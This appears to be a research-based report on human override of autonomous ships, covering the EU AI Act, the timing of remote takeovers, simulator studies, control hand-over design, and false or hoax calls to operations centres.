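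Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk AI system, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. But it does not apply directly to equipment under the EU's Marine Equipment Directive, because the Act as adopted in 2024 lists that directive among the product laws to which only a few of its articles apply, and these do not include Article 14. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it sets technical standards for AI safety components in marine equipment.

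Article 14 could therefore shape a future standard for ship controls. It may not apply to software outside the directive, because the Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes road traffic management but not shipping. Even where it applies, Article 14 is about the people an organisation assigns to oversee its system, so it would not give the harbour official a right to press the button.

### The case for wide access

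The main reason to let anyone call is that nobody can predict who will see a hazard that no one has anticipated. An owner's list of approved callers will reflect the hazards the owner has thought of. It might include the port and the traffic service but leave out the diving company, whose boat is closest to the divers.

Wide access also keeps autonomous ships as easy to call as crewed ones. A fishing boat can call a crewed ship without registering first or proving that it has a good reason. An autonomous ship that ignored calls from fishing boats would be harder to warn than the ships it replaced, and the MASS Code gives it no privilege over conventional ships.

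The best reply is that calls use up the operator's time. Suppose a centre has one operator on duty around the clock, watching 12 ships. If each ship attracts two needless calls a day and each call takes five minutes, the operator spends two hours a day on them. A genuine call at a random moment would then have a one in 12 chance of coming while the operator is busy. The real chance could be higher, because most needless calls would probably come in daylight near the coast, when more people are in the water, and deliberate false calls would raise it further.

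That justifies filtering calls, but not refusing them. Someone else could answer first, as in the BOAUT safety case, and the centre could put calls from traffic services and pilots at the front of the queue. The filter should still interrupt the operator when an unknown caller reports people in danger, so that the diving company doesn't have to wait behind a routine question from the port.

### The case for narrow access

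A mistaken call for human control wastes a few minutes, but a wrong command can cause a collision. The harbour official can see the divers, but may not know that a ferry is overtaking the cargo ship on the side it would turn towards, or how far the ship travels before it responds to the rudder. Two people with access to the controls might also give opposite orders. Every extra control point would give attackers another target.

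The best argument for letting a traffic operator slow the ship directly is that calling for human control may take too long. If the caller has to explain the problem and the ship's operator has to check it, the ship may reach the divers before they finish. The ship's operator may also be busy or may not believe the caller. A traffic operator who could slow the ship would not depend on either of them.

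This argument somewhat conflates legal authority with access to the controls. In countries where traffic services can give orders, they give them to the people running the ship, and the officer on the bridge still decides how to carry them out safely. For a crewless ship, the same order could go to the remote operator. Sweden could give its traffic services this power without giving them access to any ship's controls. They would still have to contact the operator, but would no longer need to persuade the operator to act.

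Direct access would help only when the operator cannot be reached in time. One possible compromise is to let a traffic service order a single prepared response, such as slowing to an agreed speed, if the centre has not answered within a set time. The service could not steer the ship, and the operator could cancel the order after checking the situation.

Even this limited power would be dangerous in some places, such as a narrow strait with a strong current. The owner and the traffic service would have to agree in advance where the order can be given and how the ship will respond. They would also need to test the arrangement, including what happens when the operator and the traffic service disagree.

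Ramidi (2026), who works in ship operations and risk management, proposes in *The MASS Code* that every company record such agreements in a map of who is responsible for each critical decision. The map would name who may change the voyage plan, who can override automated action and who declares a communications emergency. It would have to be clear to pilots, traffic services, ports and emergency responders. A harbour official would find it most useful on one page, with the centre's emergency number at the top.

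## From the call to a changed course: the steps and the time they take

The harbour official's six minutes have to cover steps taken by several people and systems. Somebody notices the danger, calls the centre and says who they are. The centre judges how urgent the call is. An operator answers, works out what is happening and chooses what to do. If the operator decides to take over, the ship confirms that the operator has control and only then starts to respond. Once the danger has passed, the operator gives control back to the software.

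Each study in this section timed one or two of these steps, mostly in simulators or from people's memories. Combining their results gives a rough idea of whether the whole sequence can finish in time.

### The time condition

An override can prevent an accident only if

T<sub>notice</sub> + T<sub>call</sub> + T<sub>answer</sub> + T<sub>understand</sub> + T<sub>takeover</sub> + T<sub>ship</sub> < T<sub>danger</sub>

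T<sub>danger</sub> is the time until the ship reaches the hazard, counted from when somebody could first have seen the problem. T<sub>ship</sub> is the time the ship needs to turn clear or stop after it receives the order. The other terms are how long people take at each step. Rødseth and Wennersberg's rule covers a ship whose software warns the operator. Here a person gives the warning, so the time to notice the problem and call for control comes first.

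A ship travelling at 14 knots (7.2 metres per second) would reach a fixed hazard one nautical mile ahead in 257 seconds.

| Step | Seconds taken | Seconds left | Metres left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 257 | 1,850 |
| Caller notices the danger | 30 | 227 | 1,640 |
| Caller contacts the centre | 20 | 207 | 1,490 |
| Operator answers | 30 | 177 | 1,280 |
| Operator understands the situation | 60 | 117 | 840 |
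| Operator takes over | 20 | 97 | 700 |

The ship has 97 seconds to turn. If it must travel 400 metres forward before it is clear of the hazard, the turn takes about 56 seconds, leaving 41 seconds to spare. If the operator is busy with another ship for 90 seconds before answering, only seven seconds remain. The ship is then about 50 metres from the hazard and will hit it almost as soon as the turn begins.

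Stopping requires a much earlier decision. The cargo ship at the diving site took four minutes to stop from 10 knots. If this ship loses speed at the same steady rate, it needs about 1,210 metres to stop from 14 knots, so the order would have to reach it within 89 seconds of the start. The operator answers after 80 seconds, which leaves nine seconds to order a stop.

A moving hazard can make the condition impossible to meet. Two ships approaching head-on at 14 knots each would cover the nautical mile between them in 129 seconds, before the operator had worked out what was happening. Noticing the fixed hazard one nautical mile sooner allows an earlier call and adds 257 seconds, more than all the human steps in the table take together.

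### Noticing the danger and making the call

People may see a danger for some time before they report it. Someone on shore who sees a ship heading for a dive boat might wait, assuming that the ship is about to turn. The ship could shorten this wait by broadcasting its planned route, so that a traffic operator could see at once that the route passes over the divers. This would help only people with a display that shows the route.

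Trained officers may also wait too long. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners, who are qualified to command a ship, about times when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. Collision avoidance was the most common reason for their most stressful call, although the masters had probably dealt with such encounters many times. Wróbel and colleagues suggest the junior officers may have called too late.

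The caller then has to identify the ship. A traffic operator can read its name from a screen, but a diver in a small boat may only be able to describe its colour and direction. If the centre is watching several similar ships in the same waters, it could pick the wrong one. Repeating the ship's name and position back to the caller takes a few seconds and would catch many of these mistakes.

The centre should also ask who is calling, because the operator will need to judge how far to trust a report that the ship's cameras don't confirm. It can ask while the operator is already looking at the ship. Checking the caller's identity first would delay every genuine call, so it would be worthwhile only if false calls were common enough to keep operators from the genuine ones.

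### Ranking and answering the call

When two calls arrive together, the operator should first help the ship with the least time to spare, which may not be the one closest to danger. Suppose ship A is ten minutes from a sandbank, and it will take eight minutes for the operator to understand the problem and the ship to stop. Ship B is five minutes from a fishing net, but the operator and ship need only a minute and a half to avoid it. Ship A has two minutes to spare and ship B has three and a half, so the operator should deal with ship A first.

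To rank calls this way, the person who first answers has to find out what the danger is and where it is. The centre's software can supply the ship's speed and stopping distance. If the caller misjudges the position, the ranking will be wrong, so the centre should revise it when better information arrives.

A high ranking does not help if every operator is busy. An operator who is halfway through turning one ship cannot safely leave it to answer a call about another. The centre could use a timer that passes a call to the next operator if it isn't accepted within 15 seconds. In the worked example, with 41 seconds to spare, the call could move on twice and still be answered in time, but a third move would come too late.

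In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) proposes planning operators' shifts around how quickly they have to respond. Each operator would have a readiness level with a maximum response time, which the ship's software would use to call for help early enough. On the open ocean, one operator might watch six ships, a number from MUNIN, an early research project on uncrewed ships. For mooring, each operator would probably have only one ship. A shift would mix quiet and demanding periods, and most of this mix can be planned because the routes and usual traffic are known.

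Calls from outsiders don't fit the schedule as well. The software can allow for an operator who needs five minutes to respond, but a person who has just seen a swimmer in front of the ship can't wait that long. A centre that accepts such calls would need at least one person who can respond quickly at all times, even when all its ships are in quiet waters.

### One ferry or three

Hoem (2022), in *Risk assessment in the design phase of maritime autonomous ships*, describes human action as the final and most important barrier against accidents in highly automated systems. Researchers can test in a simulator how well that barrier holds when an operator has several vessels to watch.

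In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) gave 32 participants, some qualified navigators and the others gamers, two incidents each to handle. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to detect the problem and take over.

Participants did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, when they had 20 seconds to act instead of 60, and when they had no decision support system. Monitoring passively for half an hour instead of five minutes affected their boredom but had only minor effects on their performance. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall.

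Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) give figures for the takeovers in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*. Their data appear to come from the same experiment, so their results are not independent confirmation. The number of participants, the conditions and four of the authors match.

The participants supervised a simulated milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. The ferry could avoid one boat by itself by stopping to let it pass, but this left the ferry in the path of a second boat. If the participant did nothing, the second boat hit the ferry 20 or 60 seconds after the hazard appeared. The system warned the participant that it needed help in some trials but not in others.

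The table shows the share of trials in which participants took over before a collision.

| Time available | One ferry, warning | One ferry, no warning | Three ferries, warning | Three ferries, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 100% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even operators with three ferries and no warning took over in time when they had 60 seconds, but none did when they had 20. A warning made up for much of the difference, which is a good reason to pass a caller's report to the operator at once, even before anyone has checked it.

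These percentages come from a small number of trials, so another group of participants could easily produce different percentages. The participants with three ferries also had 15 other boats to monitor, compared with fewer than ten for those with one ferry. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difficulty came from the extra ferries and how much from the busier canal.

Some participants took over in time but were already too close to another boat. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if the ferry was further from both boats than their combined length, about 15 metres. A boat travelling at 5 knots covers that distance in six seconds. In their statistical model, the chance of an adequate takeover was 69% with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds. In three sessions, the collision happened after the participant had taken control.

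A real centre would probably need more time than these figures suggest. The researchers told participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear the warning. Nobody had to come back from a break or finish a call about another ship. A large ship would also respond more slowly than a small ferry.

Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration in which one operator reliably supervised several vessels in realistic conditions. A centre that plans this should first test its own operators with its own ships and traffic, including calls that arrive at bad moments.

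*Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios*, a study by Bram, Costa and colleagues for the Swedish research institute RISE, examines emergencies on small passenger ferries. The researchers compared a ferry that had a single operator on board with one that also had support from a remote operations centre. They found that a remote operator could potentially relieve the onboard operator of some work. They also found that what mariners did differed from the written procedures, partly because of the limits of the technology.

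The study draws on interviews with only three mariners, so it is more useful for finding problems than for estimating how long a rescue takes. A lost connection is one problem to plan for. If it happens while the remote operator is handling the radio and the person on board is watching the swimmer, the person on board has to do both. The ferry needs a procedure that one person can complete alone, and the crew should practise switching to it partway through a rescue.

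### Understanding the situation

An operator who has answered the call still has to find out where the ship is, what is around it and what the software is trying to do. The worked example allows 80 seconds to understand the situation and take over, which may be enough for an experienced operator already at the controls. The first experiments on highly automated inland vessels (Shyshova and colleagues, 2024, cited by Christensen and colleagues) suggest that takeovers will take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

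People who start further away need much longer. In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, masters said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The longest times they gave were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

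The masters recalled taking control 3.2 minutes after the officer called them in their most recent emergency. If the operator in the worked example took that long, the ship would have about 15 seconds left, which is not enough time to turn. The comparison is fair for a ship that relies on sleeping crew or a centre whose operator has left the desk, but harsh if the operator is already there, because the masters' time includes the walk to the bridge.

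In practice the masters usually had more time. They estimated that they had, on average, 10.3 minutes to deal with their most recent emergency and 8.1 minutes to deal with their most stressful one, in which they took control after 3.1 minutes. These figures are based on memory, and the 47 masters are a tiny part of the profession. Masters who had been through a serious accident might remember it very differently, or might not have answered.

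The survey also suggests that operators should be able to speak to callers directly. Of the 37 masters who described the handover in their most stressful emergency, 27 said that the officer on watch had briefed them effectively. Only 18 said that the bridge alarms had informed them effectively, and 11 said that the alarms had not helped at all. A person can answer questions and mention things that no alarm covers. The harbour official can tell the operator that four divers are under the small boat, whereas an operator who sees only "third-party hazard report" on a screen has to search for them.

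For alarms that come from the ship itself, Porathe has sketched a display that shows only what the operator needs first. An icon shows the type of danger and its direction, and a countdown shows how long remains before the software acts by itself. The display also shows the weather, the software's analysis, its proposed manoeuvre and some alternatives that the operator can select with a click. If another ship radios its intentions, the operator can click on its expected route to correct the software's prediction.

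Porathe accepts that such a display is only reliable if the software has interpreted the situation correctly. If the software hasn't recognised the divers, the display might show a clear route and a small stationary boat. The operator would then have to decide whether to trust the caller or the display, with very little time to check either.

### Taking control

The operator can take control before or after fully assessing the situation. *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch*, by Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz, presents a procedure for each case, designed as part of a German project. The project's ship would steer itself for up to eight hours while an officer was on call elsewhere on board.

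In a planned takeover, the officer:

- looks at the status of the ship and its automation
- waits if the software is in the middle of a manoeuvre
- logs in to confirm who they are, and confirms that they are fit to take over
- reads the master's orders and reviews the ship and nearby traffic
- completes the checklists and then takes control.

In an emergency, the officer checks the status, logs in and takes control almost at once, leaving the paperwork until later. The software then shows the most dangerous vessel, the room available and a recommended manoeuvre, which the officer can accept, change or reject.

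Taking control early saves time when the software can no longer steer safely. At the diving site, however, the software is still avoiding other traffic correctly, so if there is time, it would be safer to let it keep steering while the operator looks around.

Hochgeschurz and colleagues based their procedures on interviews with four experienced officers and on workshops with developers and other experts. The coronavirus pandemic prevented them from watching real or simulated handovers, so they didn't measure how much time the shorter procedure saves. They also left open how the system would confirm that an officer is fit to take over. On a crewed ship, the departing officer judges this by looking at and talking to the arriving officer.

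An operator can take over without steering by hand. Porathe describes a joystick with a button that suspends automatic operation, but doubts that operators who rarely steer will keep the skill. Setting a heading and speed, or dragging points on a chart, may be safer for most manoeuvres. The joystick would remain available for emergencies.

An operator can also send a correct order to the wrong ship. *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* (Ramos, Utne and Mosleh, 2019) breaks the operator's part in avoiding a collision into tasks and looks at how people could fail at them. Cheng and colleagues count 22 possible errors in this analysis, including a command to the wrong ship. In a centre that supervises three identical ferries, the screen should show the selected ferry's name next to the controls. The ferry's confirmation of the takeover should also include its name.

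Two people can each believe that the other has control. At the end of a shift, one operator might press "release" and leave the desk while the next is still reading the log. If the release takes effect immediately, nobody is steering. A safer design keeps the first operator in control until the second accepts and the ship confirms the change. Every control station should then show the name of the person in control.

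Two people could also mistakenly steer at once, though the MASS Code's rule of one controlling location should prevent this. The ship is the best place to enforce that rule because it receives the commands from every station. It should reject commands from anyone who doesn't have control and alert them to the rejection. Otherwise, they may keep steering without noticing that their commands have no effect.

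An operator who has collapsed or is making a dangerous mistake might not release control, so the master has to be able to take over without that operator's agreement. When the master does so, the first operator's screen should make it impossible to miss that they no longer have control.

### When the link drops

A lost radio message can leave the operator mistaken about who has control. Suppose the operator asks to take over, the ship's software stops steering, and the link drops before its confirmation arrives. The software is then waiting for commands, but the operator thinks it is still steering. Requiring another confirmation doesn't solve this, because that message could also get lost.

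The designer can at least limit how long the misunderstanding lasts by fitting a switch that puts the ship into a fallback state within a few seconds of signal loss. Until the operator receives the confirmation, the screen should show that the takeover is incomplete.

The same switch helps if the link fails during a turn, but the designer has to choose its response carefully. If the operator has put the rudder to starboard and the ship keeps following that command, it will circle. If the ship centres the rudder as soon as the link drops, it may stop turning before it is clear of the danger. It might be better for the operator to send a short, complete manoeuvre, such as "turn to heading 090 and slow to 5 knots", which the ship can finish without the link. The ship's collision avoidance should still be able to interrupt that manoeuvre if the link is down and another vessel gets in the way.

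When the connection returns, the ship should hand control back only after the operator has looked at the new situation and asked for control again. The ship may have begun another manoeuvre while the connection was down, and the operator's picture may be a minute old.

In its study of remote navigation on inland waterways, MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, treats total loss of the data connection as a critical concern. It concludes that a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track. Without that fallback, remote control would do little to reduce crew numbers, at least for now.

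Porathe reaches a similar conclusion for ships at sea. Communication outages will happen and some requests for help will go unanswered, so the ship has to be able to find a solution by itself. A working telephone line to the centre is therefore not enough for a caller, because the operator may answer immediately and believe the caller but still be unable to reach the ship.

### The ship responds

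A ship with no power cannot carry out the operator's order. On 23 March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all propulsion in a storm off Norway with 1,373 people on board. Porathe has pieced together a probable account from an interim accident report and other sources. Lubricating oil was low in the ship's four diesel generators, and the automation shut them down to protect them. The ship drifted towards the shore for about half an hour before the engine crew began to restore power. At the worst point it was ten minutes and one ship's length from running aground.

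The ship was only half an hour from sheltered water when its engines stopped. Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to delay the shutdown and risk the engines. An override switch that acts only on the navigation software would not allow this. On an uncrewed ship, the operator also needs to see that a shutdown is coming and be able to postpone it, because nobody is on board to restart a generator by hand.

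Even with full power, the operator has to check that the ship is doing what they asked. The heading should begin to change within a few seconds of an order to turn, although the ship will take longer to move away from its old track. If the heading stays the same, the operator needs another way to act, such as a separate emergency stop or a radio warning to the people ahead. The worked example has 41 seconds to spare after a takeover, so a fault that takes 20 seconds to notice uses about half of them.

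### Giving control back

Hochgeschurz and colleagues propose a procedure in which the software can take over again once the crew have dealt with the critical situation and conditions are back within the range the software can handle. This works well if fog or heavy traffic triggered the ship's call for help, because the ship can detect when either has cleared.

The test doesn't work at the diving site. The software detected no departure from the conditions it could handle, so the ship would pass the test immediately. The operator might steer away from the divers, return control and move on to another call. The software would then plot a route back to the original voyage plan, which could take the ship over the same divers from a different direction.

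Before returning control, the operator has to mark the diving site as closed and check the new route, as with any other cue. This might take another minute or two, during which the operator still can't help anyone else. A centre that counts an operator as available as soon as the ship has turned away will underestimate its workload.

Forgetting to return control is also dangerous. The ship might continue on the operator's last heading with its collision avoidance suspended while the operator watches another screen. The centre could set a reminder to sound when an operator has control but hasn't sent a command for some time. If the operator still doesn't respond, the ship should treat them as absent.

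The operator should also tell the caller what has happened. The harbour official needs to know whether the divers can stay in the water. The official may also know that the divers will move to another site in an hour. If nobody calls back, the official may reasonably ring again and take up more of the operator's time.

### A cautious manoeuvre to buy time

Much of the sequence is spent waiting for people while the ship continues at full speed. In 2025, Christensen and colleagues proposed using this time by having an AI choose one cautious manoeuvre as soon as something looks wrong. The ship carries out that manoeuvre until an operator takes over or the alert clears.

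The system has two stages because large AI models are too slow and expensive to run on every camera image. A fast monitor compares camera images with data from the vessel's earlier operation. If the scene is unusual enough, the monitor alerts the operator and starts a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text together.

Ordinary software first works out which parts of the image are open water. It draws several short, numbered paths there and discards any that leave the water or pass too close to its edge. The vision-language model then selects one of the remaining paths or the option to hold position. With only these choices, the model can still misjudge the scene, but it can't produce a route across a quay. The vessel's normal steering system then follows the chosen path.

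Christensen and colleagues tested the model's choices on 40 harbour scenes. They asked people which manoeuvres were acceptable and which was best, then compared these judgements with the model's majority choice over three attempts. The model's choices matched people's judgements more often than those of simple rules such as holding position, keeping to starboard or heading for the clearest water. In scenes with a fire, its choices also took the vessel further from the flames. Scene understanding was almost as good in models that answered in under 10 seconds as in the best slower ones. In a live harbour run, the whole sequence worked, from the alert through the manoeuvre to the operator's takeover.

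These results are stronger evidence for the idea than for this particular system. Agreement with human judgement on still images doesn't show that the system would reduce collisions, and the live run involved only one vessel. The system uses only cameras, which are least useful at night and in fog. The rest of the system depends on the fast monitor, but the evidence for that monitor comes from a small experiment. The second stage never starts if the monitor doesn't classify the diver's flag as unusual.

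The possible gain is large, though. In the worked example, suppose the software recognises that something is wrong and begins to slow the ship 10 seconds after the start. Slowing at the same steady rate as before, the ship would stop about 570 metres short of the hazard, even if nobody had called an operator. If an operator instead ordered the same stop after answering a call and taking a minute to understand the situation, the ship would reach the hazard before stopping.

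A ship that slows whenever something looks unusual will also slow for harmless things, such as a regatta or an oddly painted boat. Each false alert delays the ship, may surprise the crews of vessels behind it and takes up an operator's time. The designers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers. Christensen and colleagues hope that the system will help one operator supervise several vessels, but they tested it with only one vessel. The number of alerts an operator could handle is therefore still unknown.

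An operator who takes over also has to understand what the ship is doing. The planned procedure from Hochgeschurz and colleagues would make the operator wait until the manoeuvre was over, but an emergency takeover has to work immediately. If the ship is turning to avoid the divers and the operator doesn't know why, they may instinctively turn it back. Christensen and colleagues therefore have the model display a brief reason for its choice, which the operator can read before touching the joystick.

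## How the switch can be misused

The harbour official was honest and correct about the divers. Other callers will make honest mistakes, and a few will lie. An operator can also misuse the switch by taking control of a ship that was operating well on its own.

Misuse covers any use of the switch that is needless, mistaken, self-interested or malicious. The remedy depends on the reason for the misuse. The threat of prison may deter a hoaxer, but it will not deter someone who sincerely believes that a ship is about to hit a swimmer. Because it might also discourage that person from calling the next time, when the danger is real, failure to use the switch is part of the same problem.

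### Mistaken calls and needless takeovers

Suppose the cargo ship turns to starboard to pass behind a ferry. A yacht lies further off on that side, and its skipper sees the ship's bow swing to point at the yacht. The ship's planned route turns away once the ferry has passed and leaves the yacht 400 metres of room. The skipper doesn't know this and calls the centre.

The call takes a few minutes of the operator's time. It becomes dangerous only if the operator believes the skipper and turns the ship back to port, towards the ferry.

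Professionals also misread a ship's movement. *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* (Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones) describes a 2015 collision between a car carrier and a ferry in the River Humber. An illusion of relative motion and the restricted view from the bridge disoriented the pilot, who then took the wrong action. If a pilot can misjudge the movement of the ship he is on, a yacht skipper can misjudge the movement of a ship half a mile away.

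An operator can make the same mistake by taking control needlessly, when the software is handling the ferry correctly but the operator doesn't trust it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, link this kind of behaviour to feelings and attitudes such as trust, and note that people can react to computers much as they react to human colleagues. An operator who had a fright with a ship one day might therefore distrust it the next, in a situation that it handles well.

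Transferring control is itself risky. The crew of the destroyer USS John S McCain believed they had lost steering in the Singapore Strait and mishandled the controls while transferring them. The ship veered off course and hit the tanker Alnic MC, and sailors on the destroyer died. Palbar Misas and colleagues take this account from the US accident investigators. The accident happened on a crewed warship, so it does not show how often a takeover from shore would go wrong, but it does show that a mishandled transfer can kill people.

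### Callers who lie

A self-interested caller wants the ship to get out of the way. For example, a motor yacht is crossing the cargo ship's path and has to give way. Its skipper calls the centre and falsely claims that the yacht's engine has failed, so the operator slows the ship and the yacht crosses ahead of it.

If a yacht skipper's lie saves five minutes and nobody gets hurt, the skipper will probably try it again. The same lie is possible with a crewed ship, but an officer on the bridge may see the yacht's wake. A port could also give a false reason, asking a ship to wait "for safety" when the crane crew is actually late.

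A hoaxer usually gains nothing except the reaction. *Coast Guard Seeks Serial Hoax Caller in Puget Sound Area* (Schuler, 2014) reports that the vessel traffic service in Seattle received a Mayday at 11 p.m. from a man who said five people were abandoning a burning fishing vessel. Two helicopters, a Coast Guard boat and a sheriff's boat went out to search.

That hoax reached the rescuers through a traffic service, one of the callers a remote operations centre would trust most. If the centre gives priority to calls from traffic services, a stranger's story relayed by one can get the same priority. The operator should ask whether the traffic service has observed the danger itself or is passing on a report.

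Someone who pretends to be a pilot or a port official gets the operator's attention, and perhaps more trust than they should. Successfully impersonating the operator is more dangerous because it gives the impostor control of the ship, so commands need much stricter checks than calls for human control.

*SAFE-MASS Sociotechnical Array Framework for Evolving Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, by Praestegaard Larsen, Rauffet and Espes, describes the weak points in general terms. Besides false AIS data, it identifies the links between ship and shore, which are obvious targets because remote control depends on them. An attack on the ship's alert system could also stop a critical alert from reaching the operator. An attacker could block a genuine call from an override switch in the same way, and might find this easier than faking one.

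The size of this risk is unclear. Palbar Misas and colleagues cite an EU research project, MOSES, which attributed 43% of the causal factors in its loss scenarios for autonomous ships to cyber-attacks or connectivity problems. Analysts identified these factors in imagined accidents, and the figure includes both deliberate attacks and ordinary dropped connections.

An attack on a crewless ship would also be harder to recognise and respond to, because nobody on board can check whether the instruments are right or take the wheel. Palbar Misas and colleagues think that no maritime system can be completely secure, so they want operators to practise operating safely during an attack. A useful exercise for an override switch could be responding to an unexpected name on the display that shows who has control.

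### Failing to use the switch

The opposite failure is not using the switch when the ship needs help. In one of Asplund and Ulfvengren's sessions, a simulated ship changed course for a boat without AIS. The participant missed the change in the sensor data and noticed the boat only on the camera. Because the ship had already corrected its course, the participant concluded that everything was fine and wanted little more information.

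Several other participants reasonably said that ships meet all the time and that an autonomous ship has to manage such meetings without help. Some of them then received a clear warning about a meeting and didn't look into it. People who have seen thousands of ordinary encounters can mistake a dangerous one for another ordinary one.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people use automation, well or badly, into four groups. One of these, "misuse", means relying on automation too much. An operator who misuses automation in this sense would tend to use the override switch too little.

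| What happens on the ship or ashore | Parasuraman and Riley's term |
|---|---|
| The operator switches the AI's control on or off by choice | Use |
| The operator trusts the AI too much and misses its error | Misuse |
| The operator trusts the AI too little and takes over needlessly | Disuse |
| The owner gives one operator 12 ships without considering whether a person can watch them all | Abuse |

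Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse, which comes from designers and managers, can promote both misuse and disuse. An operator with 12 ships has little choice but to rely on the software most of the time. The owner may point to the override switch as the safeguard, but Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* calls it a common misconception that an emergency override or approval button is enough to give operators meaningful human control.

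The same workforce can both distrust the software and rely on it too much. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) reports that research has often found both problems among operators. Training that only warns operators about the software's errors could therefore reduce overreliance but increase distrust.

The four terms don't cover everybody who might use an override switch. The yacht skipper who misread the turn was never a user of the AI, though distrusting it resembles disuse. The skipper with the imaginary engine failure may trust the AI completely and is counting on it or its operator to give way. Better displays and training might help with the first skipper but wouldn't affect the second.

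### Why most calls would be false

Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Designers often cause false alarms by setting an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate, which is how common the danger is. Calls from outsiders work like an alarm in this respect.

Suppose autonomous ships have 10,000 encounters with other vessels or hazards, and the AI makes a dangerous error in five of them. People nearby call about 80% of the errors. They also call, mistakenly, about 1% of the encounters that the AI is handling correctly. The centre then receives:

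- real calls: 80% of 5 = 4
- false calls: 1% of 9,995 = about 100.

Only about one call in 26 is real. The callers stayed quiet in 99% of the safe encounters, but there are so many safe encounters that false calls still far outnumber real ones.

Suppose the operator takes over after every call, and that this averts an accident in two of the four real cases. If each needless takeover has a probability p of causing an accident, the 100 false calls cause 100p accidents on average. The policy then does net harm when p is greater than 2%. This treats all accidents as equally bad, although scraping a quay is less serious than running over a diver.

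The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions, all of which are illustrative:

| Case | Takeovers after real calls | Needless takeovers | Accidents averted | Break-even risk per needless takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover after every call | 4 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| The AI errs once instead of five times | 0.8 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| Callers mistakenly report 0.1% of safe encounters | 4 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
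| The operator checks each call first | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10% |

In the second case, a smaller share of calls will be real as the AI improves, even if the callers are as careful as before. A centre that judged its callers by how often they were right might stop listening to them just as its ships became safer, even though the remaining real calls would be as valuable as ever.

In the last case, the operator correctly dismisses nine out of ten false calls but also dismisses one of the four real ones. Because the check takes time, the other three takeovers avert an accident only a third of the time. Checking saves half as many people from the AI's errors as taking over every time, so whether it is worthwhile depends on p, the chance that a needless takeover causes an accident. If p is 5%, checking leads to half an accident fewer than having no switch, while taking over every time leads to three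 more. If p is below about 1.1%, taking over every time is the better policy.

Choosing properly between these policies requires knowing p, which will differ between a wide bay and a crowded harbour. The number of false calls is easier to estimate because coast guards have counted theirs for decades.

### False alarms at sea

The US Coast Guard received 156 false distress calls on the Great Lakes between October 2025 and July 2026, including three confirmed hoaxes, according to NBC 26's *False distress calls on the Great Lakes strain Coast Guard resources*. Several news outlets gave a figure of 187 for 2026. The Coast Guard's *Coast Guard raises awareness of hoaxes amid false distress calls* (2026) initially gave the same figure, but the Coast Guard has since corrected it and now gives 187 as the yearly average.

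Hoaxes make up a larger but still small share of false alarms in Scotland. The Courier's *Increase in malicious Coastguard call-outs on coast of North Sea* reports that 143 of the 2,162 false alarms across Scotland since 2017, or almost 7%, were hoaxes. The Press and Journal's *Malicious false alarms to coast guard more than doubled since 2018* reports that 58 of 1,073 false alarms in the north of Scotland over three years were malicious. The coastguard logged the other 1,015 as made with good intent.

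These counts probably miss some of the lies. In Britain, the officer who takes the call decides whether the intent was good or malicious, according to The Courier's *Idiotic calls putting Courier Country coastguards in danger*. A giggling teenager's hoax is easier to recognise than a skipper's calm report of an engine failure that never happened. A remote operations centre could therefore record self-interested calls as honest mistakes for a long time.

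Hoaxes are also a small part of a rescue centre's work, although the share varies from place to place. Hansard (1998), the official record of the UK Parliament, lists six hoaxes among 895 incidents at Falmouth in 1996 and 19 among 316 at Forth. False calls in general can rise sharply without an obvious reason. WOSU (2017) reported an increase on the Great Lakes from 55 to more than 160 in a year. A Coast Guard officer could see no pattern, though some callers had probably mistaken fireworks for flares. A remote operations centre staffed only for an average year would have struggled with such an increase.

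An emergency beacon is more like a one-press switch than a radio call is, because it sends an alert without any conversation. Beacons also have a much worse record than radio calls. According to Knox (2024), an analyst with the US satellite search and rescue programme, only about 2% of beacon activations in the United States are confirmed as distress. The programme received 22,248 activations in 2023, including 9,052 confirmed false alerts from aircraft beacons, 4,410 from ships' beacons and 3,120 from personal ones.

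Many of these false alerts happen when people handle the beacon. *Prevent False Alerts*, an archived US government page, attributes them to curious passengers and to crew members who remove a beacon to paint behind it. Satellites can usually detect a beacon that has been on for only a few seconds. A call button on the deck of an autonomous ferry would also attract curious passengers.

Calls that begin with a conversation seem less likely to be false than beacon alerts. A fire captain in Traverse City, Michigan, put false calls at 20% to 30% of his department's medical responses, according to WCMU's *Coast Guard* (2026). The comparison is rough, because people fall ill ashore far more often than ships sink, so a higher share of medical calls would be real anyway. Still, a dispatcher can ask a caller what they have seen, which isn't possible with a beacon. This is a good reason to build the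 ferry's call button as an intercom.

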